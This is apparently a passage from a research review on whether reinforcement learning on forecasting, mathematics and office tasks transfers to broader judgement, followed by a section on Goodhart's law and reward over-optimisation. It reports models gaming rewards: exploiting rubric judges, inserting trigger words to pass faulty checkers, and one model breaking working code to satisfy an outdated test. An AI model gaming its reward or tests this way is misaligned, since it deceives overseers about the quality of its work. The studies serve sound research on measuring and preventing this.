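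It may also matter whether a model learns to predict and act at the same time. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions before giving them reinforcement learning. One version of a 4-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the actions, a second learned the actions and the computer's replies together, and a third learned the replies first and then the actions. Before reinforcement learning, all three solved about 4.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. After identical reinforcement learning, the version that learned both together solved 7.2%, compared with 5.6% for the actions-only version and 5.3% for the replies-first version. On a separate test of code editing, they solved 13.9%, 9.7% and 10.0%, in the same order.

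The third version had as much practice at prediction as the second but gained almost nothing from it. This is discouraging for training a model on forecasts first and teaching it to give advice later. For an 8-billion-parameter model, learning both together lowered the success rate on a single attempt from 12.3% to 11.0% but raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to advice, because a person asking for advice usually gets only one answer.

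Developers can also train an agent to write out a forecast before each action. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that when they introduced this late in training, the model learned to write plausible but inaccurate predictions. They got better results by first training the model on many records of tasks, with summaries of what happened later inserted before the actions. They then rewarded it for completing the task and for accurately forecasting its own success. The forecasting reward combined correctness and Brier score in the same way as Damani and colleagues' reward. The 2-billion-parameter model did better at search and mathematics than models trained by other methods, but the improvement came from the whole programme, not from the forecasting score alone.

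### What the world-model theorem implies

A mathematical argument also supports a connection between prediction and general ability. According to Zuo and colleagues, Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model, an internal model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. A 2026 paper by Santiago Cifuentes extends the result to environments that involve chance or that the agent can only partly observe.

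The theorem implies that a general agent can predict the results of its actions. It doesn't imply that training a model to predict will make it a general agent, just as learning anatomy doesn't make someone a surgeon, even though all good surgeons know anatomy.

Zuo and colleagues argue that an agent that can predict the response to an action before taking it can, in principle, do at least as well as one that can't. In practice, the agent also has to use its predictions well. They cite a 2026 study by Qian and colleagues in which agents had access to a world model but failed to use it for planning.

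The theorem does give developers a reason to protect a model's ability to predict. In Zhang, Makhija and colleagues' experiment, training only on actions made the model worse at predicting the computer's replies than it had been beforehand. If general ability requires a world model, this kind of training could eventually limit what an agent can do.

### How event forecasting differs

Event forecasting is most like next-word prediction in the range of subjects it could cover, since people can write questions about medicine, war, business or their own lives. Existing training sets, such as the Tübingen group's collection of news questions, are much narrower. The orbit study suggests that this narrowness matters, because its model trained on 20 billion tokens but only one kind of problem.

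The amount of signal differs far more. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information, so the outcomes of all 7,076 questions that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules would fit in 885 bytes, and even a million outcomes would fit in 125 kilobytes. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues' terminal sessions contain roughly 320 million tokens of computer output for a model to predict. Answers to open-ended questions contain more information, but in reinforcement learning the model mostly learns whether each of its guesses was right.

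A small training signal can still be useful, because the model has already learned a great deal from next-word prediction. A few thousand outcomes are enough to teach it that dramatic events usually don't happen, or that it should be less confident, but they provide very little information about how economies or governments work. This fits the evidence that forecasting training has mostly improved how models set and report probabilities.

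The other large difference is whether the model's own actions affect the outcome. An agent in a terminal learns what happens when it does something, and can use that knowledge the next time it has to choose. Most forecasting questions are about events that the model's answer doesn't affect. A model can learn to predict next year's unemployment without learning whether a particular person should change jobs, since that depends on what would happen if they did and if they didn't.

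Trainers could bring forecasting closer to the agent experiments by asking models to predict the consequences of choices. For example, a model could predict whether each of several changes to a program would make it pass its tests, and the trainer could then test every change. This works for software because the trainer can reset the computer and try each change from the same starting point, which isn't possible with a decision such as changing jobs.

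## Do gains from training on mathematics and other checkable tasks spread?

Forecasting is one of several tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers have done much more RL on mathematics and programming than on forecasting, so there is more evidence about whether gains from that training spread. The experiments are also easier to control, because nobody has to wait for events.

Comparing a mathematics-trained model with an ordinary chatbot reveals little, because they differ in both their training questions and the source of their rewards. The mathematics model was rewarded by a verifier, a program that checks the final answer, while the chatbot was rewarded by a reward model. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the questions and the reward separately.

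Each run started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no chatbot training, used the same RL algorithm, and went through 5,000 prompts 15 times. Depending on the run, the prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), open-ended requests to a chatbot, or a mixture. The reward model had no access to the correct answers.

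The table gives the percentage of correct answers for mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA). For AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which test conversation, it gives win rates against older OpenAI models.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
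| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

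Chat requests have no row with a verifier because they have no correct answers to check.

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the programming score from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems included almost no programming. Training on chat requests with the reward model did nearly as well on programming. It also came within a point of the mathematics-trained model on MATH500, even though only 4.4% of the requests were about mathematics. So neither the subject of the prompts nor the kind of reward made much difference to mathematics or programming. The verifier runs didn't improve on GPQA, but that test has only 198 questions, and the score changed by 4 points when one of the other runs was repeated.

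Both the training prompts and the type of reward affected conversational performance. The model trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 29.9% on AlpacaEval, while the one trained on chat with the reward model scored 61.2%. The mathematics model also improved little after the fifth pass through the data, gaining less than 3 points by the fifteenth, while the chat model gained 19.

Forecasting questions cover many subjects and have definite answers, so the run closest to forecasting training is the one that used a verifier and questions from many subjects. It scored only 5 points higher on AlpacaEval than the mathematics run. More data may not help much. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many questions of this kind, scored 30.3%.

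Yin and colleagues also trained some models in two stages. Adding mathematics training with a verifier after the chat training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%, but adding training on questions from many subjects lowered it only to 60.4%. A developer who trains an existing chatbot on forecasting would follow the same order, so using a wide range of questions might limit the damage.

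### What the conversation tests measure

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 requests, an AI judge compares the model's reply with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and a statistical adjustment removes the advantage of longer replies. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison with an older version of GPT-4 on 500 prompts. Yin and colleagues used an open-weight model, Qwen2-72B, as the judge. When they repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2% to 21.9% and the mathematics-trained model's fell from 29.9% to 8.9%. The chat-trained model scored higher under both judges, but the percentages depend heavily on which judge is used.

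The judge reads a single reply to a single message, and nobody tests the reply by acting on it. For example, one of the training requests was for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A judge could easily prefer a clear, well-organised list without checking whether the hotels exist or are affordable.

The reward also resembles the test, since the reward model and the judge both estimate which reply is more appealing. The gap between 29.9% and 61.2% is good evidence that training with verifiers doesn't teach a model to write replies that judges like, but much weaker evidence that a verifier-trained model would give worse advice, particularly since a model can also learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

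Training on mathematics raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a conversational test, from 26.5% to 64.2%, probably in part because the model learned the basic skill of ending its replies. The starting model kept writing until it hit the length limit in 25.6% of its replies, and the mathematics-trained model did so in only 3.2%.

### Transfer between checkable subjects

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, built a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions, on one category of puzzle at a time. Training on games raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised algebra to 52.9% and geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. There were also small losses, such as a drop from 6.5% to 4.3% on ARC,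 a set of abstract pattern puzzles, after training on games.

The algebra result is surprising because, in a related experiment, practice on a mixture of games raised the model's success at an unfamiliar game only from 0% to 3.3%. If the model didn't learn a skill that worked in other games, such a skill is unlikely to explain a 22-point gain in algebra.

Gains can also transfer mainly in one direction. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (July 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then calculated generalisation bounds, which are minimum accuracies on new questions that hold with 95% confidence.

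The method relies on compression. The researchers first trained a model with ordinary RL, then taught a copy to imitate it while changing only 3,984 numbers, which they rounded to five possible values. For mathematics, they could store the whole change in 7,726 bits. There are relatively few changes that short, so it is unlikely that one of them would fit 456,285 training problems by luck. The main part of the allowance for luck is approximately

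√(7,726 × ln 2 / (2 × 456,285)) = 0.077,

or about 8 percentage points. Smaller allowances for estimating accuracy from a sample of problems and answers bring the total to about 11. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the ordinary RL models.

Zhu and colleagues then tested each compressed model on the other subjects. Mathematics training helped in all of them. On general knowledge, it raised the guaranteed minimum accuracy to 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. After training on database queries, the guaranteed minimum for mathematics was 4.0 points below the original accuracy. With these sample sizes, a guaranteed minimum is about 2.4 points below the measured score, so the actual loss was probably less than 2 points.

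Practice with the answer format, rather than better reasoning, could explain the large gain on general knowledge. The mathematics and general-knowledge tests both required the model to put its final answer in a box, and marked unboxed answers wrong. The programming and database tasks used other formats. A model that had learned only to box its answers in mathematics would still have had an advantage on general knowledge.

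Whether gains spread depends on the training method as well as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics and found that most hadn't improved in other areas. Models trained with RL did better in those areas than models trained to imitate written solutions. To check this, the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The imitation version learned from a larger model's correct solutions, and the RL version was rewarded for correct answers.

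| Test | Starting model | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The RL and imitation models were almost equally good at mathematics, but imitation seriously damaged performance on other tasks. Huan and colleagues found that imitation also changed the model's choice of words much more widely than RL did. When they asked for a resignation email, the RL model's answer contained 14 words or word pieces that the starting model would have ranked differently. The imitation model's answer contained 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in a mathematics solution.

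Imitation doesn't always do such damage. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026), Cao, Tan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to imitate solutions to abstract logic and number puzzles. The models improved by up to 14.6 points on realistic tasks such as detective stories. Practice at deduction, or working out what follows from given rules, helped most. Practice at abduction, or finding the most likely explanation of an observation, helped least, though it is closer to what a forecaster does with a news report. The differences were small. One model's best average score on the realistic tasks was 70.1% after deduction and 69.3% after abduction, and the other's was 58.7% and 56.8%.

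### From office work to software

All of these experiments used short problems. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, August 2026) reported transfer between much longer tasks. The researchers, from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. A program checked the final state of the files and services, and the reward was the share of requirements the model had met.

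None of the training tasks involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model solved about 42 more of the test's 731 tasks. On 40 new office tasks, its success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5%.

The model also ran formal tests of its code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and started testing earlier. It reread less, and its finished changes added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

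In individual cases, the trained model's behaviour looks a good deal like judgement. In one software task, the original model wrote correct code, then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model identified that the test conflicted with the user's request. An office task involved reconciling a library's history books with other records. The original model extracted 44 books from a partial reading of a spreadsheet and checked its list, but not whether it had read the whole catalogue. The trained model compared two views of the spreadsheet before relying on either.

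These cases come from tasks that only the trained model completed, and Ritchie and colleagues chose the clearest ones. The experiment was a single run with no comparison model. Before RL, the researchers also trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, because the original model rarely got far enough to earn a reward. The trained model may have picked up the habit of testing from Kimi rather than from the reward.

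### Skill, habit, format or hidden ability

A model that gets better at programming after practising mathematics may have learned a skill that both subjects need, such as dividing a problem into steps, or a habit, such as checking its work. It may only have learned to present its answers in the format the test requires. Or RL may have taught it nothing new and made it use abilities it already had more often. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to very different expectations about whether the model's advice will improve. A habit of checking evidence would be useful in advising someone on whether to change jobs, but a habit of formatting answers for a test would not.

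Yin and colleagues tested the format explanation by sorting the wrong answers on MATH500. The starting model got 1.8% of the problems wrong only because of the format, and 26.6% wrong because of its reasoning. After mathematics training with a verifier, these figures fell to 0.6% and 19.6%, so format accounts for 1.2 points of the 8.2-point improvement. However, the reasoning errors included endless repetition and answers that only restated the problem, so some of the other 7 points may have come from the model learning to finish its answers properly.

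Yin and colleagues didn't classify the errors in programming, where format seems to matter more. The model's HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics problems, then reached 81.1% after five. A model is unlikely to forget how to program and then relearn it from mathematics. Yin and colleagues think the early scores mostly reflect how quickly each model learned the format. An 8-billion-parameter starting model scored only 32.9% on HumanEval, well below the smaller one, which also suggests that these tests understate what models can do before this training. On MBPP, another programming test, the larger model's score rose from 9.8% to 43.1% when the researchers corrected the way it wrote line breaks.

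Learning the answer format may also explain some of the results from *REASONING GYM*. During training, the model could earn up to 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format. After training on the library's mathematics puzzles, it improved by 9.7 points on MATH, where the prompts included no worked examples, but by only 0.5 points on GSM8K, where each prompt included eight. Those examples would already have shown the model how to format its answers. But GSM8K is also easier, and the model had less room to improve there.

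The best evidence for a habit is the increase in software testing after training on office work. But habits can also do harm. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. They first had it imitate correct counterexamples. Because every statement in the training set was false, the model learned to try to refute every statement it was given. They also tested it on 347 true theorems in the same style of prompt. It recognised 27% of them as true before this training and none afterwards.

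The researchers then continued training with RL, using two rewards. One gave credit only if the conclusion failed in the proposed counterexample, and the other also gave partial credit for meeting the statement's conditions and using the right format. Both resulting models solved 50% of the counterexample problems, so that score alone gave no reason to prefer either reward. But the model trained without partial credit recognised 65% of the true theorems, compared with 34% for the model trained with it.

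To find out whether RL adds abilities or draws out existing ones, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times and count how many problems it solves at least once. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 50% per attempt. The original model would still have about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.95³²). If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should catch up with the trained one as the number of attempts grows.

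*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the original models catch up with the trained ones, and eventually overtake them, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's answers could add new ways of reasoning, which is another reason to suspect that Kimi's examples mattered in the office-work experiment.

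Yin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 90 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 8 | Solved within 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 22.3% | 33.3% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 14.3% | 28.4% | 38.9% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 12.1% | 29.4% | 42.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 11.7% | 26.9% | 36.7% |

The mathematics-trained model solved almost twice as many problems as the starting model on the first attempt, but only about a sixth more within 32 attempts. The starting model hadn't overtaken it by then, except on the 30 problems from the 2026 competition. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to settle whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can when training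 follows a planned sequence of problems.

Zhu and colleagues' compression results also suggest that RL mostly draws on existing abilities. The change that made their model better at mathematics took up less than a kilobyte, which is too little to hold much new mathematics but could easily hold a habit or a format. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 chat requests were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and programming, while conversation kept improving up to 5,000.

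Drawing out an existing ability is still valuable, especially for advice, because no program can pick the wisest of 32 answers. But RL of this kind can't supply knowledge or insight that the original model lacks.

### Where gains have spread

The biggest gains were in models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. When Yin and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, mathematics training with a verifier raised its HumanEval score only from 54.9% to 56.7% and its AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3%. Stojanovski and colleagues trained the same Llama model on mathematics puzzles, and it gained 1.1 points on MATH, compared with 9.7 for their Qwen model. The Qwen model could also follow instructions, so that ability doesn't fully explain Llama's smaller gains. But developers usually give forecasting training to models that already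 follow instructions, so they shouldn't expect gains like the 24 points in programming.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight RL models with the models they were trained from, most of which could already follow instructions. On average, the RL models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in others.

Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in programming, and one in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects improved mathematics and programming, but gains in one knowledge-based subject didn't reliably carry over to another. Forecasting, like law and medicine,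 requires weighing incomplete and conflicting evidence. If training on forecasting has similar effects, it could improve a model's scores on mathematics tests without improving its medical or legal advice.

The office-work result suggests that gains can spread between very different subjects if both require the same way of working. Office tasks and software repairs both involve many steps, and an unchecked early mistake can spoil the rest of the work. Forecasting requires little of this multi-step work and checking when the model is given a fixed set of news summaries, but more when it starts by doing its own research.

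Most of the models in these studies have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than many models in practical use. The exception is the office-work model, which has 122 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion at a time. A larger model may have less to gain from RL, because it already checks its work and answers in the right format. But it may also have more unused ability for RL to draw out.

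## When does a rising score stop tracking what it stands for?

Developers choose a score because it correlates with something they want. Once they train a model to raise the score, it can rise without any improvement in what they want. Goodhart's law predicts this but doesn't explain how it happens or how much damage it does. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law.

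### The four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of luck. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a forecasting model, tests them all on the same questions, and keeps the one with the best score. Measured as a distance above the average, each version's score is its true quality plus its luck. If quality and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, a version's expected quality is

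score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of luck) = score × ½.

Suppose quality and luck each have a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of the 100 versions will score about 3.5 points above average, but its expected quality is only about 1.8 points above average. A developer who could see quality directly would find a version about 2.5 points above average. Choosing by score still helps a good deal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that if luck of this kind is the only problem, a higher score always means higher expected quality. The developer will be disappointed by the winner's results on new questions, but won't have made the model worse.

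Extremal Goodhart happens when selection favours scores so extreme that their usual relationship to what they stand for no longer holds. Among people who answer similar questions, someone with an average Brier score of 0.15 probably forecasts better than someone with 0.20. But someone with an average of 0.0001 has probably answered only questions with near-certain answers, such as whether France will still exist next week. An employer who hired the person with the lowest score in the world would get someone like this.

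In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A bank might notice that its best forecasters also give the best advice, because both tasks depend on knowing a lot about companies. If it then taught all its analysts to lower their probabilities, since most forecasting questions resolve No, their scores would improve, but their advice would stay the same because they had learned nothing about companies. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. This form of Goodhart matters most to whether forecasting training improves judgement, because even if good forecasters usually have good judgement, some ways of raising a forecasting score may not improve it.

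Adversarial Goodhart requires another person or system with a different goal. For example, a company might pay managers a bonus for accurately forecasting when their projects will finish. A manager who forecast December but could finish in October then has a reason to delay the project by two months to make the forecast accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "Cobra effect", after a story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

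These forms often occur together, and the damage they do can vary widely. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

### Why rare, very large errors are worse

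A quantity is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not extremely rare. Wealth is heavy-tailed because some people are thousands of times richer than average. Nobody is ten times as tall as average, so height is light-tailed.

Suppose a program scores answers, and quality again has a standard deviation of one point. The program is accurate except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds between 10 and 10,000 points. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 10 answers will almost never encounter the fault, and will get an answer about 1.5 points better than average. But a developer who picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers will almost certainly get the one to which the fault added the most points, and its quality will be about average.

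Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the score as true quality plus an independent error. As the required score rises, the expected quality of the selected answers keeps rising without limit if the error is light-tailed enough, because an extremely high score is then strong evidence of high quality. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, expected quality falls back to the average.

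A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. Developers measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives answer x the probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it P(x), the divergence is

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model is 0 if they behave identically. Kwa and colleagues show that using it as a safeguard can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. If the starting model gives a faulty answer worth 1,000 points once in a million replies, and training makes it do so once in a thousand, the average score rises by about one point. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, so the model looks almost unchanged, and its typical reply is no better.

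They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed for both random text and text from a chatbot, though one test was ambiguous. They then used a computer search to look for text with unusually high scores and found none that would make this kind of failure likely, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

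An upper limit on the reward prevents the problem, and forecasting rewards already have one. No forecast can beat a Brier score of 0, so no single answer can earn an enormous reward. But Kwa and colleagues warn that capping a reward causes trouble if the goal itself is heavy-tailed. In their example, a share-trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to care about huge gains or losses. The value of good judgement may well be heavy-tailed too, because a few decisions, such as whether to evacuate a valley below a damaged dam, can matter more than thousands of others.

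### The rise and fall of reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how true reward changes as a developer optimises harder for an imperfect measure of it. Asking people to rate huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and tracked how the gold score changed.

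One way of optimising was best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with the number of answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The gold score is 0 for the starting model. α is the initial improvement per unit of d, and β controls how quickly further optimisation undoes it. The slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). It returns to 0 at d = α/β. The table shows an example with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

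| d | KL divergence | Number of answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the best of 22,000 answers gives the same true reward as choosing the best of six, even though the reward model's score is much higher. At d = 4, the gain has disappeared, and beyond that the answers are worse than the starting model's. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to selections from up to 1,000 answers and found that it held for up to 60,000, which is far short of the 24 million that d = 4 corresponds to.

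RL followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), and had to move the model much further from its starting point to get the same effect. But with both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept climbing.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. Enlarging the model that wrote the answers from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made little difference to where the gold score peaked. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early, and didn't raise the best gold score the model could reach.

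Luck alone can't explain the fall, because under regressional Goodhart a higher score always predicts higher quality. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. In their theory, quality shouldn't fall if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, so they suspect that the features a reward model overrates often make answers worse.

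### What recent work has added

The rise and fall still occurs with much newer models and a different kind of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. The reward came from a cheap AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions, using criteria written by doctors.

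The stronger judge's score rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. By step 600 it was about 28%, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers had climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The stronger judge can make mistakes too, but if it were only too strict, its scores would have been lower throughout training and would not have started to fall partway through.

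Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by hiding a random part of each rubric at every step, so the model couldn't rely on the same criteria being rewarded each time. Hiding about half of the criteria raised the average late-training score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak score hardly changed, so the method mainly protected gains the model had already made.

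Rubrics may be easy to exploit because they mostly reward a model for including things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it examined went to things an answer should include, and 8.6% to things it should avoid. After training, the model met 14.9 percentage points more of the "include" criteria but 2 points fewer of the "avoid" criteria. This pattern is worrying for advice, because one dangerous suggestion can outweigh several helpful ones.

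*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains why true reward at first rises in proportion to d. In its simplified model, answer quality follows a bell curve, and no selection method can raise expected quality by more than a fixed multiple of the square root of the KL divergence. The amount of preference data sets a second limit. With M comparisons, the best possible gain grows roughly as √(log M), so increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this limit by only about 40% in the simplest case.

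They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. The peak gain fitted √(log M) very well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. So collecting more preference data lets developers optimise harder before the peak, but it takes much more data to get a little more improvement. Where the reward model is accurate may matter more. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that over-optimisation depends on accuracy among the very best answers, since training moves the model being trained towards them.

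Checkable rewards can also fail when the checker makes mistakes, and the pattern of the mistakes matters more than their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that they had deliberately given errors. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, accuracy levelled off too early, because almost every answer received the reward after about 50 steps.

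When models were rewarded for any answer that contained a particular word, the harm to accuracy depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models added the word to mostly correct solutions, and their accuracy levelled off below what they could have reached. With "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Few answers contained the word at first, so testing the checking program before training would have found a low error rate.

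The training reward may not reveal such a collapse. Suppose a checking program accepts 50% of a model's answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 70%, but 40% of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 50% to 70%, while correct answers have fallen from 45% to 42%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, even with access to every answer, reward and change to the model, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. The developer needs outside information, such as human checks on a sample of accepted answers.

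### Overfitted benchmarks

Scores on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, can become misleading in a similar way. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a fixed set of examples and the goal is to do well on new ones. Researchers had worried for years that, by testing model after model on the same examples, the whole field was slowly overfitting to them.

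Older evidence was reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new version of ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. But the models that did best on the old test also did best on the new one, and each extra point on the old test went with slightly more than one on the new. If researchers had been tailoring their models to the old test, later gains should have been smaller on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new photographs were a little harder.

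*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data as they work, and the final ranking uses another part that they can't see. The two scores usually agreed well, with little sign of serious overfitting.

A language model's score can also rise because its training text included the test questions and answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and those that were better at reproducing GSM8K's text tended to drop further. The strongest models showed little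 or no drop, so overfitting inflated some models' scores but didn't explain the field's progress.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that some companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the top score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high, which is an example of regressional Goodhart. The researchers also trained a model on Arena data and more than doubled its win rate on a test with similar prompts. Part of that gain may be real skill at answering visitors' questions, but it also gives companies with more of the data an advantage that may not show up on other tests.

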